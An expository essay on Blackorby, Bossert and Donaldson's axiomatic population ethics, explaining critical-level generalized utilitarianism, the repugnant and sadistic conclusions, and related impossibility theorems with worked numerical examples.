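# Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson on population ethics: critical-level utilitarianism and the impossibility theorems

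## Comparing populations of different sizes

Population ethics, a part of moral philosophy and welfare economics, asks how to rank outcomes in which different numbers of people live. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson approached this question with the axiomatic method of social choice theory. They stated exact conditions that a ranking ought to meet, then proved which rankings, if any, meet them all. They found that no ranking can meet several strongly intuitive conditions at once. The ranking they defend, critical-level generalized utilitarianism, counts an added life as an improvement only if the person's lifetime well-being is above a fixed positive level.

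A government that funds prenatal care or designs an aid package for a poor country affects how many people will live as well as how well they will live. These are the first examples in Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson's *Population Ethics and the Value of Life* (2005). In the *Introduction* to their 2005 book, they add public education, legal birth control, public health spending and social security, along with the decisions of individual parents, whose children go on to have children. The problem is most visible in environmental forecasts. One forecast might have a large population, low living standards and wars over scarce land, while another has fewer people who live better. Anyone who prefers the second has weighed quality of life against numbers, and the standard tools of welfare economics give no rule for this because they compare the same people across two outcomes. Kenneth Arrow's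 *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) started the axiomatic study of social rankings with a fixed population, and Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson remark in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (2001) that the field mostly ignored population questions afterwards.

### From the 1984 paper to the 2005 book

Blackorby and Donaldson (1984), longtime colleagues at the University of British Columbia, used social choice theory in *Social criteria for evaluating population change* to derive a class of rankings from axioms, and named it critical-level generalized utilitarianism. The philosopher Derek Parfit published *Reasons and Persons* in the same year, and his objections to the existing theories shaped much of the later work in the field. Bossert called the 1984 paper the starting point of much subsequent work on population ethics in the Canadian Economics Association's *CEA Fellow*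 profile of Blackorby.

Bossert, who took his doctorate at Karlsruhe in 1988 and later became a professor at the Université de Montréal, then joined them. In *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (1995), published in *Econometrica*, the three let birth dates and lifespans vary as well as population size. They reached the same class of rankings from the axiom that, roughly, how well off dead people were should not affect how we rank the options still open. Their book, *Population Issues in Social Choice Theory, Welfare Economics, and Ethics* (2005), gathers most of the work. It presents the verbal argument separately from the mathematics, and it examines rival rankings at length as well as defending the ones they favour. Donaldson died in June 2026, according to his Dignity Memorial obituary (2026). Bossert has continued to work on critical levels with others, most recently in *The structure of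 critical sets* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2025).

### Whole histories and whole lives

For Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, a population principle is a rule that ranks complete histories of the universe, from the remote past to the distant future, by how good they are. They mostly require the ranking to be a full ordering, which means that it is transitive and that, of any two histories, one is at least as good as the other. A ranking is transitive if, whenever one history ranks no lower than a second and the second ranks no lower than a third, the first also ranks no lower than the third.

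Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson also consider only welfarist principles, which compare histories using nothing but the lifetime utilities of everyone who ever lives. A person's lifetime utility is a number that measures how good their whole life is for them. If two histories contain the same people with the same lifetime utilities, they are equally good, whatever else differs between them. Because so much depends on this number, Blackorby and colleagues want it to rest on a comprehensive account of well-being, such as those of the philosophers James Griffin and L. W. Sumner, rather than on income or passing pleasure. For simplicity, they discuss only human beings, though the principles extend to other sentient animals.

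Well-being is measured over whole lives because a rule that looks at it year by year can recommend killing. Suppose two people are alive this year, one at a level of 10 and the other at 4, so the average is 7. If someone painlessly kills the second person, the average among the living rises to 10. A rule that maximizes average well-being in each period therefore recommends the killing, provided that no one else is affected. This result disappears when the average is taken over complete histories. The killing shortens the victim's life but doesn't change the number of people who ever live, so it lowers the average of lifetime utilities if the lost years would have been good.

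Total utilities can be meaningfully compared across populations of different sizes only if the scale of lifetime utility has a defined zero. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson set zero at a neutral life, one that is as good for the person living it as a life without any experiences. A life above zero is worth living as a whole, and a life below zero is not. When the number of people is fixed, the choice of zero hardly matters for comparing totals, because adding the same amount to every utility raises both totals equally. When the numbers differ, the choice can reverse the ranking. Two people at 5 have a larger total than three people at 3 (10 against 9), but adding 10 to every utility gives the three people the larger total (39 against 30).

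Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson hold that people who do not exist have no interests or preferences, so nobody gains by being brought into existence, however good the life, and nobody loses either. They therefore reject reading "worth living" as "better than never having existed". Someone who is glad to have been born may well be right that their life is good, but they cannot be claiming that existence is better for them than non-existence. Surviving a dangerous illness is different, because the same person exists in both outcomes and the comparison is between a longer life and a shorter one.

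The proofs don't need this claim, which concerns how to interpret the numbers, but it matters when choosing which conditions to give up. If a good life were a benefit to the person created, it would be hard to deny that creating one without harming anyone improved the outcome. Without such a benefit, whether an extra good life makes the world better is an open ethical question. Blackorby and colleagues use this reasoning against Pareto plus, the condition that adding a life worth living is always an improvement if no one else is affected.

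### Total and average utilitarianism

Two simple rules were already available. Total utilitarianism, which Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson usually call classical utilitarianism, ranks histories by the sum of lifetime utilities. Average utilitarianism ranks them by that sum divided by the number of people who ever live. The two rules agree whenever this number is the same in both histories, because dividing two totals by the same number cannot change which is larger, so economists working with fixed populations did not have to choose between them.

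Parfit objects that the total view implies the repugnant conclusion. According to this conclusion, however well a group of ten billion or more people live, we can imagine a far bigger group that would be better, other things being equal, even if everyone in it leads one of the "lives that are barely worth living". Ryberg (2019) quotes Parfit's original wording in *Repugnant Conclusion*.

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson use a slightly stronger and more exact version of the repugnant conclusion. A principle implies it if, for every population of n people at a positive utility level ξ and every lower positive level ε, the principle ranks some larger population at ε as better. The total view implies it. Ten people at 100 have a total utility of 1,000, so 1,001 people at 1 are better, with a total of 1,001. If the lower level is 0.01, the larger population must exceed 100,000. In general, the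 larger population is better whenever it has more than nξ/ε members. Since ε is positive, this number is finite however high ξ is.

Blackorby and colleagues describe the repugnant conclusion as preferring mass poverty to very good lives for fewer people, and they agree with Parfit that it is unacceptable. Their requirement that a principle avoid it is nonetheless quite weak. The conclusion covers every combination of population size and well-being levels, so a principle needs only one exception to avoid it, a group at one level that is no worse than any larger population at some lower positive level. Because the requirement is so weak, an impossibility theorem that uses it is hard to evade by adjusting the numbers.

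Average utilitarianism avoids the repugnant conclusion, since it ranks a population with an average wellbeing of 100 above one with an average of 1, however large the second population is. But because it ignores population size, it also implausibly ranks a world of ten billion people who all live at 100 below a world in which only one person ever lives, at 100.001.

### Critical levels

To find where the two rules differ, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson consider adding one person to a history while everyone else stays exactly as well off. The critical level is the lifetime utility at which the addition leaves the history equally good. The addition makes the history better if the person's lifetime utility is above the critical level and worse if it is below.

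On the total view, the critical level is always zero, because adding a person at zero leaves the sum unchanged. On the average view, it is the population's current average. Adding someone at 50 to a population that averages 50 makes things neither better nor worse, while adding someone at 40 makes things worse, even though the newcomer's life is well worth living and nobody else loses anything.

Average utilitarianism's moving critical level causes worse problems when the average is negative. Blackorby and colleagues give the case of two people with lifetime utilities of 6 and −14, so the average, and therefore the critical level, is −4. Suppose a third person is added with a utility of −2. This person's life is worse than a life without experiences and helps no one, but it raises the average to about −3.3, so average utilitarianism counts the addition as an improvement. Total utilitarianism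 gives the more sensible answer here, since the total falls from −8 to −10. Blackorby and colleagues regard negative critical levels as unacceptable in any principle, and they reject average utilitarianism for that reason alone.

If we know how a principle ranks populations of equal size, and what its critical level is for every population, we know the whole ranking. Suppose we want to compare two people at 10 with four people at 6. We can add two imaginary people to the smaller group, one after the other, each at the critical level. By definition, this leaves the smaller group's outcome as good as it was. Both groups now have four people, so we can compare them using the principle's ranking of populations of equal size.

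On the total view, the imaginary pair are added at a wellbeing level of zero, so the smaller group's sum stays at 20 and the larger group, with 24, is better. On the average view, they are added at 10, which raises the smaller group's sum to 40 and makes it the better one. The two views agree on every comparison between populations of equal size, so they differ only in the level at which they add the pair. The 1984 proposal used one fixed level for every population, and Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson later argued that this level should be above zero.

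### The four basic axioms

Blackorby and colleagues hold four conditions constant while they test others. Most of the theorems start from these four or close variants.

*Strong Pareto* applies when the same people live in both histories. If each person is equally well off in both, the histories are equally good; if no one is worse off in the first and someone is better off, the first is better. This rules out discounting future people's well-being. A rule that discounts by date of birth would rank two histories differently if the same person, with the same lifetime utility, were born in 2000 in one and in 2100 in the other. Strong Pareto also rules out egalitarian rules that count a gain to the best-off person as a change for the worse because it widens inequality. Some readers will object to that, and for certain results Blackorby and colleagues use a weaker condition, which requires only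 that raising everyone from one equal level to a higher one be an improvement.

*Continuity* rules out sudden jumps in the ranking when utilities change slightly and the population is fixed. The main rule it excludes is leximin, which compares the worst-off people first and turns to the next worst-off only to break a tie. Under leximin, utilities of 5 and 10 are better than utilities of 5 and 8. If the 5 in the first pair falls by any amount, even to 4.999999, the ranking reverses, however much the other person would lose under the second pair. Continuity still allows priority for the worse off, as long as that priority has a finite weight.

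*Anonymity* requires that two histories be equally good if they differ only in the identities of the people. This excludes favouritism towards particular people and also resolves what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Many policies change who is born, so a policy that leaves later generations poorly off may be worse for none of them, because they would not otherwise have existed. Suppose a couple can have one child with a lifetime utility of 60 or a different child with 40. By anonymity, having the second child at 40 is as good as having the first at 40, and by strong Pareto, having the first at 60 is better than that. The first option is therefore better, although choosing the second would have harmed no one. Anyone who thinks an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody has to reject one of the axioms used here.

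*Existence of critical levels* requires that for every population there be some utility level at which adding one person leaves the outcome equally good. A rule on which every new person makes things worse, at any utility level, violates this condition. So does a rule that leaves a range of additions unranked and has no level at which an addition is exactly as good as no addition. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, point out that for some principles and some distributions a critical level may not exist or may not be unique. Strong Pareto guarantees uniqueness. If 3 and 5 were both critical levels for the same population, adding a person at 3 and adding that person at 5 would be equally good, but strong Pareto implies that the second is better.

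Total and average utilitarianism satisfy all four axioms, and so do versions of each that give extra weight to the worse off. Choosing among them requires a further condition on how to compare populations of different sizes.

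## Critical-level generalized utilitarianism and the argument for it

Critical-level generalized utilitarianism gives every history a value and ranks histories by that value. If n people ever live, with lifetime utilities u₁ to uₙ, the value is

[g(u₁) − g(α)] + [g(u₂) − g(α)] + … + [g(uₙ) − g(α)],

or Σ[g(uᵢ) − g(α)] for short. The number α is the critical level, and it is the same for every population. A person added at α contributes g(α) − g(α), which is zero.

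The function g turns each person's utility into the amount it contributes to the value of the history. It is continuous and increasing, and g(0) = 0 by convention. If g leaves utilities unchanged, the principle is critical-level utilitarianism, which adds up uᵢ − α across people. If α is also zero, the result is the total view. If g is strictly concave, each further unit of utility counts for less the better off a person already is, so the worse off get priority. Suppose g(10) = 10 and g(20) = 16. Two people at 10 then contribute 20 in total, while one person at 0 and another at 20 contribute 16, although the utilities sum to 20 in both cases.

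Under critical-level utilitarianism, the value of a history also equals average utility minus α, multiplied by the number of people. So for a given average, a larger population is better when the average is above α and worse when it is below.

The critical level is easy to confuse with the neutral level, which concerns how good a life is for the person living it. The critical level reflects a judgment about outcomes. With α = 2, a life at 1 is good for the person who has it, but adding it makes the history worse. Peter Hammond and Partha Dasgupta also argue for a constant critical level above neutrality, but they hide the difference by setting the critical level at zero, so a neutral life has a negative utility on their scales, as Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) point out in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*.

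### A family and Euclid

Blackorby and colleagues test the principle on an example Parfit first used in 1976. A single parent has a disabled child, whose lifetime utility will be 0 unless the family spends extra resources on them. In option x, the parent does so, and the child's utility rises to 5. In option y, the parent has a second child and spends the resources on that child instead. The critical-level column uses α = 2 and leaves utilities untransformed.

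| Option | Parent | First child | Second child | Total | Average | Critical-level value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 6 | 5 | none | 11 | 5.5 | 7 |
| y | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 4 | 6 |

The total view ranks y above x, which many people find counterintuitive. Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts α for each person, so x has a value of 11 − 2α and y has a value of 12 − 3α, and x is better whenever α is above 1.

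Priority for the worse off cannot by itself make x better than y. If α = 0, then x is worth g(6) + g(5) and y is worth g(6) + g(6), so y is better however strongly g favours the badly off. The disabled child at 0 adds nothing to the total, and the second child at 6 adds more than the first child at 5. Priority does help when α is positive. If g is strictly concave, a critical level somewhat below 1 is enough to make x better.

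The average view also ranks x higher if we consider only the family. Blackorby and colleagues add Euclid, who is long dead and whose lifetime utility is the same in both options. If it was 4, average utility is 5 in x and 4 in y, so x is better. If it was −10, the averages are 1/3 and 1/2, so y is better. The ranking switches at −8. On the average view, then, a parent deciding whether to have a second child may need to know Euclid's lifetime utility. On the critical-level view, Euclid adds the same amount to both options, so he doesn't affect their ranking.

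### How much may the unaffected matter?

*Utility independence* requires that the ranking of two histories not depend on the well-being of people who are equally well off in both, though it may depend on how many such people there are. *Existence independence* requires that the ranking not depend on their number either. Let (u, w) be the distribution that combines the people in u with those in w. Then existence independence requires that (u, w) be at least as good as (v, w) exactly when u is at least as good as v, for all u, v and w.

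A principle can satisfy the weaker condition and fail the stronger one. Blackorby and colleagues describe a rule whose critical level is zero for populations of up to three people and 9 for larger ones. When Euclid is included in the population, this rule ranks y above x, whatever his utility was. If we learn that Euclid had an equally well-off twin brother, the second child becomes the fifth person instead of the fourth, so the rule subtracts 9 and ranks x above y.

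Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson argue for existence independence mainly through a story about a lost space colony. A small group leaves Earth and, several generations later, settles on a planet of a distant star. The colonists lose contact with Earth, and from then on neither group affects the other. Existence independence lets the colonists rank their options in an important decision by looking only at their own population. Under utility independence alone, they might first have to know how many people live on Earth, and under the average view they would also have to know how well those people live.

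Blackorby and colleagues also give a practical reason. We know very little about the numbers and well-being of the long dead, or of future people whom our choices will not affect, so a principle that needs this information is hard to use. They concede that someone who thinks the total number of people who ever live matters in itself could defend utility independence, and would think that the colonists lack a relevant fact.

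### The characterization theorem

Existence independence is a strong axiom. A population principle satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto, continuity and existence independence, and has a critical level for at least one population, if and only if it is a form of critical-level generalized utilitarianism. It is easy to check that the formula satisfies the axioms. The proof in the other direction, which Blackorby and colleagues give in full, has three steps.

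*Comparisons between equal numbers are additive.* Suppose that raising Ann's utility from 4 to 6 exactly makes up for lowering Bob's from 1 to 0, and that raising hers from 6 to 9 does too. The two gains to Ann are then worth the same. Existence independence guarantees that such trade-offs between Ann and Bob don't depend on what happens to anyone else, so all gains and losses can be measured on one scale. Together with continuity and strong Pareto, this implies that any ranking of populations of the same size, for sizes of three or more, must go by a sum of transformed utilities. Anonymity makes the transformation, g, the same for each person. It must also be the same for each population size, because adding unaffected people to both sides of a comparison cannot change the result.

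*The critical level is the same for every population.* Suppose that for some population w, adding a person at level α leaves the history equally good, so that (w, α) is as good as w. By existence independence, we can add the members of any other population u to both sides, so (u, w, α) is as good as (u, w). The people in w are unaffected, so we can then remove them from both sides, and (u, α) is as good as u. So α is also a critical level for u, and strong Pareto rules out a second one.

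*Extra people at α make the numbers equal.* As before, we can add people at α to the smaller population until the sizes match, and the first step then tells us how to compare the results. In the family example with α = 2 and untransformed utilities, x becomes 6, 5 and 2, with a sum of 13, against 12 for y. In general, if u has n members and v has m, with n larger than m, then u is at least as good as v exactly when

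Σg(uᵢ) ≥ Σg(vᵢ) + (n − m)g(α).

Subtracting ng(α) from both sides gives the critical-level formula. If both populations have fewer than three members, we can first bring them up to three in the same way.

The axioms do not fix the value of α, but avoiding the repugnant conclusion requires it to be positive. If α is zero or negative, every life at a positive level ε contributes a positive amount, g(ε) − g(α), and enough such lives will outweigh any population of excellent ones. If α is positive, lives between zero and α contribute negative amounts, so no number of them can be better than a population at or above α, whose value is zero or more.

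Spears and Stefánsson derive critical-level generalized utilitarianism in another way. They start from axioms that Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber used in 2014 to characterize a rival principle, on which a person's weight depends on their rank from worst off to best off. They then replace one of those axioms with a much weaker independence condition, which applies only to populations of equal size.

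### What existence independence rules out

Anyone who accepts the other axioms but rejects critical-level generalized utilitarianism has to reject existence independence. That condition excludes the average view and a concern for equality across the whole population. Egalitarians who have this concern reject the proof at its first step, before population size comes into it. Suppose someone's well-being can rise from 5 to 10. This removes an inequality if everyone else is at 10 and creates one if everyone else is at 5. An egalitarian may think the gain is worth a larger sacrifice by another person in the first case than in the second. The function g cannot represent this difference, because it gives weight to how badly off people are but not to how they compare with others.

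The space colony example seems to me a much better argument against averaging than against egalitarianism. It is hard to see why Earth's average should bear on what the colonists do. But someone who thinks inequality is bad even between people who never meet will say that Earth's living standards are relevant, and the example gives them no new reason to change their mind.

In practice, the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) prove in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that if there is a large enough background population, which exists whatever we choose, the average view comes to agree with critical-level utilitarianism. The critical level is then the background population's average. To see why, suppose that N unaffected people have an average utility of c and that an option adds m more people. The average over everyone then exceeds c by

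(sum of the added people's utilities − mc) / (m + N).

The numerator is the critical-level value of the added people, with c as the critical level. When N is very large, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the numerator determines how the options rank.

The background population need not be huge. Suppose the family lives among N other people whose average utility is zero. The overall average is then 11/(2 + N) in x and 12/(3 + N) in y, so x is better with fewer than nine others, the options tie at nine, and y is better with ten or more. Ranking y above x agrees with the total view, as it should, because the background average is zero.

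Tarsney and Thomas estimate conservatively that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs, compared with fewer than 10¹⁰ humans alive today. Because most of those animals were small and died young, Tarsney and Thomas suggest that average welfare in the background population may be close to zero, and perhaps slightly negative. If so, average utilitarians who count animals should agree with something close to the total view in most ordinary choices. They might still disagree with it about choices that affect an astronomically large future population, because how large the background must be depends on the options. Many egalitarian views similarly come to have the same implications as views that give priority to the worse off.

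This result supports additive principles, but it gives less support to Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson's version, because a background average near zero is no reason to adopt a positive critical level. The result also doesn't justify existence independence, because the level that the average view ends up with still depends on how well the dead lived.

A defender of the average view could respond by counting only people in the part of the future that we can affect. Tarsney and Thomas show that two people who both do this can produce an outcome that both consider worse than another they could have produced. The first person must create either one life at 0, which will be over before the second person chooses, or one later life at −1. The second person then creates either three lives at 5 or one life at 6. If the first chooses the life at 0, the second will create the single life at 6, since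 6 is a higher average than 5. If the first chooses the life at −1, the second will create the three lives at 5, because the bad life lowers the average less when there are more good lives. For the first person, the resulting averages are 3 and 3.5, so they create the life at −1. Both would have preferred the life at 0 followed by the three lives at 5.

### Killing, and where one life ends

The principle implies that adding a life with utility between zero and α makes things worse, but it does not imply that ending such a life would make things better. Blackorby and colleagues call the belief that it does a widespread misconception. Let α be 2, and suppose that two people have lifetime utilities of 4 and 1. The value is (4 − 2) + (1 − 2) = 1. If someone kills the second person and this cuts their lifetime utility to 0, the value falls to (4 − 2) + (0 − 2) = 0. The principle still subtracts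 α for the victim, who counts among the people who ever live. If the second person had never existed, the value would have been 2.

The same holds for any α, because α cancels out when two histories contain the same number of people. A positive critical level can therefore never change the ranking in favour of a killing that leaves the number of people who ever live unchanged. Blackorby and colleagues add that only a critical level other than zero can distinguish killing from not creating in this example. On the total view, the history with the killing and the history in which the second person never exists both have a value of 4.

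This answer depends on subtracting α exactly once per life, so it also depends on what counts as one life. Thornley bases an objection on this in *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*. He imagines a machine that replaces some of Emile's cells with those of a planned new person, Leah. At setting 0 Emile walks out unchanged, and at setting 1,000 the person who walks out is entirely Leah. Suppose that the stretch of life before the machine is worth 5, the stretch after it is worth 4, and the critical level α is 4. If both stretches belong to one life, the value is 9 − 4 = 5, so using the machine is better than Emile skipping it and living a life worth 8. If they belong to two lives, the value is (5 − 4) + (4 − 4) = 1, so using the machine is worse than Emile skipping it and living a life worth only 6. If there is a sharp point at which one life becomes two, then replacing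 a few more cells lowers the value from 5 to 1. On the total view, the value is 9 at every setting.

One reply is that a life can be worth less than the sum of its parts. But to remove the drop completely, joining the two stretches would have to reduce their total value by exactly 4, and adding each further moment of life would have to do the same. Anyone whose next moment was worth less than 4 by itself would then be better off dead.

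Another reply is to make the subtraction increase gradually as the person who walks out becomes less like Emile. This avoids the drop, but it brings back a version of the Euclid problem. Thornley imagines a scientist who can create either a replica of Tutankhamun, whose further life will be worth 9, or a new person, whose life will be worth 10. With a critical level of 4, the new person adds 6. The replica adds 9 if Tutankhamun's life is resuming, and 5 if this is a new life. If the subtraction comes in degrees, the better choice depends on how closely the replica's memories and desires match those of Tutankhamun, so the scientist has to find out about the mind of someone who died over three thousand years ago.

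Critical-level utilitarians can avoid this by holding that a life cannot resume once it has stopped, so anything that follows is a new life. Thornley objects that a wonderful life with frequent momentary gaps would then count as a long series of short lives, with α subtracted for each. With enough gaps, it would be worse than a population of awful lives. He also considers people who repeatedly divide in two. If α is subtracted for each new branch, a family tree of good branches can be worse than any population of awful lives. If α is not subtracted for new branches, enough branches that are barely worth living can outweigh any number of wonderful lives, much as in the repugnant conclusion.

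None of this is possible with current technology, though Thornley argues that his cases break no known law of nature. I think a critical-level utilitarian can accept the drop in Emile's case fairly easily. The reply about killing already treats continuing a life as very different from starting a new one, and anyone convinced by it should expect that difference to appear wherever one life turns into another. The cases in which people divide are harder to explain away, because both answers have implications that the principle's defenders would want to avoid. A lower α makes the drop in Emile's case smaller, but it also brings the principle closer to the total view.

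## The impossibility theorems and the choice among population principles

Any positive critical level conflicts with Pareto plus, because some lives worth living fall below it. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson accept this conflict. They prove that Pareto plus, together with three much weaker conditions, implies the repugnant conclusion.

### From Pareto plus to the repugnant conclusion

Blackorby and colleagues' proof needs only mild assumptions about populations of equal size. The first is anonymity. The second is minimal increasingness, the weak substitute for strong Pareto, under which an outcome improves if everyone moves from the same level of utility to a higher shared level. The third is weak inequality aversion, under which dividing a given total of utility equally never makes an outcome worse.

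Suppose that ten people each have a utility of 100, and that 981 people with a utility of 1 are added one at a time. Pareto plus implies that each addition is an improvement. The 991 people now have a total utility of 1,981, so the average is slightly below 2. Weak inequality aversion implies that giving everyone this average makes things no worse, and minimal increasingness implies that then raising everyone to 2 makes things better. So 991 people at 2 are better than ten people at 100.

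The argument also works for other numbers. We can get from n people at ξ to a larger population at ε by picking a level δ between zero and ε and adding more than n(ξ − ε)/(ε − δ) people at δ. In the example, this threshold is 10 × 98 / 1, or 980. It is finite for any such levels, so the repugnant conclusion follows in full.

The proof fails if equalizing utilities can make things worse. The philosopher Theodore Sider described such a principle, geometrism, which gives full weight to the highest positive utility and less and less weight to each one below it. If each weight is half the one before, two people at 10 are worth 10 + 5 = 15, while one at 14 and one at 4 are worth 14 + 2 = 16, although the second pair has less total utility. Geometrism satisfies Pareto plus and avoids the repugnant conclusion, but it favours the better off, and Sider did not endorse it.

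Blackorby and colleagues give up Pareto plus instead, because in their view the unborn have no interests to respect. This reason has little force against someone who thinks that more good lives make a world better without making it better for anyone. They make a similar judgment themselves when they endorse the *negative expansion principle*, which says that adding a life with well-being below zero makes things worse if no one else is affected, even though on their view a person who is never born is not spared anything. Most of the case against Pareto plus therefore has to rest on the theorem, and so on how bad the repugnant conclusion is.

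*Revisiting variable-value population principles* lists Michael Huemer and Torbjörn Tännsjö among those who suggest that the repugnant conclusion may be acceptable. Anyone who agrees can keep all four conditions and read the proof as an argument for that conclusion.

### Two sadistic conclusions

Rejecting Pareto plus in favour of a positive critical level also has an unwelcome result. If α is 30, one person at −30 has a value of −60 and four people at 10 have a value of −80. Critical-level utilitarianism so ranks a world of one person with a bad life above a world of four people whose lives are all worth living.

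Gustaf Arrhenius coined the name "sadistic conclusion" for results like this, but the literature uses it for two different claims. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000), Arrhenius defines it as the claim that, for some existing population, it can be better to add people with bad lives than people with good ones. In their theorem, Blackorby and colleagues compare whole populations rather than additions. A principle implies their version if any population of equally bad lives is better than some larger population of lives worth living. This is close to what Arrhenius calls the Strong Sadistic Conclusion. The abstract of Blackorby and colleagues' paper, as published in 2003, drops the name and uses "priority for lives worth living".

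The average view implies the added-people form but not the whole-population form. Sakamoto (2022), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, starts with ten people at 10. Adding 100 people at 1 lowers the average to about 1.8, while adding one person at −1 lowers it only to 9, so the average view favours adding the bad life. It avoids the whole-population form because a population of good lives always has a higher average than a population of bad ones.

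### Why independence leads to the conflict

Blackorby and colleagues prove that no principle can satisfy the four basic axioms and utility independence, have no negative critical levels, and avoid both the repugnant conclusion and the whole-population sadistic conclusion. The result also holds if existence independence, a stronger condition, replaces utility independence.

Given the basic axioms, utility independence allows the critical level to vary with the number of people but not with how well off they are. So n people at utility level u have a value of n·g(u) − Sₙ, where Sₙ is the sum of the transformed critical levels for all n people. With a fixed critical level α, Sₙ is n·g(α).

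Now suppose that a principle avoids the repugnant conclusion. Then there is some group of n people at ξ that is at least as good as any larger number m at some lower positive level ε:

n·g(ξ) − Sₙ ≥ m·g(ε) − Sₘ for every m above n.

The left side is fixed, while m·g(ε) grows without limit as m increases, so Sₘ must grow at least as fast as m·g(ε), apart from a constant. The lives of m people at ε/2 are still worth living, but because g(ε/2) is smaller than g(ε), their combined value, m·g(ε/2) − Sₘ, falls without limit as m increases. Any population of bad lives has a fixed value, however low, and the value of a large enough population at ε/2 will be lower.

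If the critical level shrinks towards zero as the population grows, the average subtraction eventually becomes smaller than g(ε) for any positive ε, and the repugnant conclusion returns.

This argument doesn't use the ban on negative critical levels. The ban matters more if someone gives up independence, because it then rules out the average view and several related views.

### Principles without independence

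*Number-dampened utilitarianism* multiplies average utility by a weight f(n) that depends on population size n. It is equivalent to the total view when f(n) = n and to the average view when f(n) is constant. In 1983 the philosopher Thomas Hurka proposed combining the two views in a principle that resembles the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng later gave this idea an exact form.

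In one of Ng's versions the weights are 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, with each increase 0.9 times the last, so they approach 10 but never reach it. This avoids the repugnant conclusion, because any population at 1, however large, has a value below 10, and one person at 100 has a value of 100. But if a single person lives at −100, adding a second at −2 changes the value from −100 to 1.9 × −51 = −96.9, so the principle counts adding a bad life as an improvement. It also implies the added-people sadistic conclusion. In Arrhenius's example, which starts with one person at 100, adding two people at 1 gives a value of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94.

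*Restricted critical-level utilitarianism* avoids negative critical levels. Blackorby and colleagues devised it after Hurka suggested a similar restriction on the number-dampened principles. It uses three different rules, depending on average utility:

- if the average is above α, it ranks populations by critical-level utilitarianism;
- if the average is positive but no higher than α, it ranks them by the average;
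- if the average is zero or negative, it ranks them by the total.

Every population in a higher class is better than every population in a lower one. With α = 30, the population of four people at 10 is in the middle class and the population of one person at −30 is in the lowest, so the population of four is better.

| Principle | Existence independence | No negative critical levels | Avoids repugnant conclusion | Avoids whole-population sadistic conclusion | Avoids added-people sadistic conclusion |
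|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Critical-level, α > 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Restricted critical-level, α > 0 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Average | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number-dampened, bounded weights | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Under the restricted principle, the ranking can again depend on Euclid's lifetime utility. Take the parent who can either help a disabled child (x) or have a second child (y), and let α be 2. If Euclid's lifetime utility was 10, both averages are above 2, the values of x and y are 15 and 14, and x is better. If it was −14, both averages are negative, the totals for x and y are −3 and −2, and y is better.

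The restriction doesn't remove the added-people form either. Let α be 30 again, and suppose one person already lives at 1,000. Adding one person at −30 gives a value of 970 − 60 = 910. Adding four people at 10 gives 1,040 − 150 = 890. Both averages are far above 30, so the restricted principle ranks these options exactly as critical-level utilitarianism does, with adding the one bad life above adding the four people at 10.

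### The case for keeping independence

Blackorby and colleagues reject the total, average and number-dampened principles because each implies negative critical levels or the repugnant conclusion. A restricted average view, which uses the average when it is positive and the total otherwise, avoids both. They reject it because it keeps the average view's stark trade-offs when the average is positive. The other restricted number-dampened principles that avoid both have to give moral significance to particular population sizes, because they need a boundary between small and large populations. It is hard to see how to set that boundary without considering how many people the universe can support, which is a fact about what is possible rather than about what is good.

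This leaves a choice between critical-level utilitarianism and its restricted version. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson prefer the unrestricted version because they care more about existence independence than about avoiding the sadistic conclusion.

The sadistic conclusion follows from a judgment that is already explicit in the principle, that each additional person at 10 makes things worse. Start with one person at −30, whose life has a value of −60. Raising this person to 10 improves the value to −20. Each further person at 10 then lowers the total by 20, so with four people at 10 it is −80, which is worse than the original −60.

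This shows that the sadistic conclusion is not a further defect beyond having a positive critical level, but it does not show that the additions are bad. Arrhenius includes the conclusion among the counterintuitive results that an acceptable theory should avoid, and he can treat the absurdity of the combined result as evidence against the individual steps. Someone who has no view about whether adding a single life at 10 makes the world worse might reasonably become more doubtful that it does after seeing that this claim leads to the sadistic conclusion.

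Blackorby and colleagues give another reason not to be concerned with the sadistic conclusion, which is that the restricted and unrestricted principles agree on the best option whenever some available option has an average above α. This works for the whole-population form of the conclusion but not for Arrhenius's. In the example with one person at 1,000, both options have averages far above α, and under both principles the best option is to add the life at −30.

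A better reply in that case is that adding no one has a value of 970, higher than either 910 or 890. The principle would therefore recommend adding the bad life only if one of the two additions were unavoidable. The ranking is still hard to accept, but it would seldom guide a decision.

### How far the conflict extends

Several theorems suggest that giving up independence usually still leaves some form of the sadistic conclusion, which makes the case for giving it up much weaker than it would otherwise be.

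Arrhenius's own theorem has no independence condition. He proves that a complete ranking based only on well-being must imply at least one of the repugnant conclusion, the added-people sadistic conclusion and a preference for unequal populations with lower average well-being, if it meets three modest conditions. First, it must rank a population above another of the same size if everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second. Second, if adding some worse-off people is bad, adding a larger number of people who are even worse off must be at least as bad. Third, enough very good lives must be able to outweigh one slightly bad life.

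*Revisiting variable-value population principles* extends the conflict to principles that, when everyone within each population is equally well off, rank n people at level a by f(n)(a − γ). Here f is a positive weight that never falls as the population grows, and γ is a fixed reference level. The total, average, critical-level and number-dampened principles all have this form. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga add a *limit property*, which requires that if enough people at one level join any group, the result is at least as good as if everyone were slightly below that level, and no better than if everyone were slightly above it. They prove that any principle of this form that has the limit property and avoids the repugnant conclusion implies the added-people sadistic conclusion.

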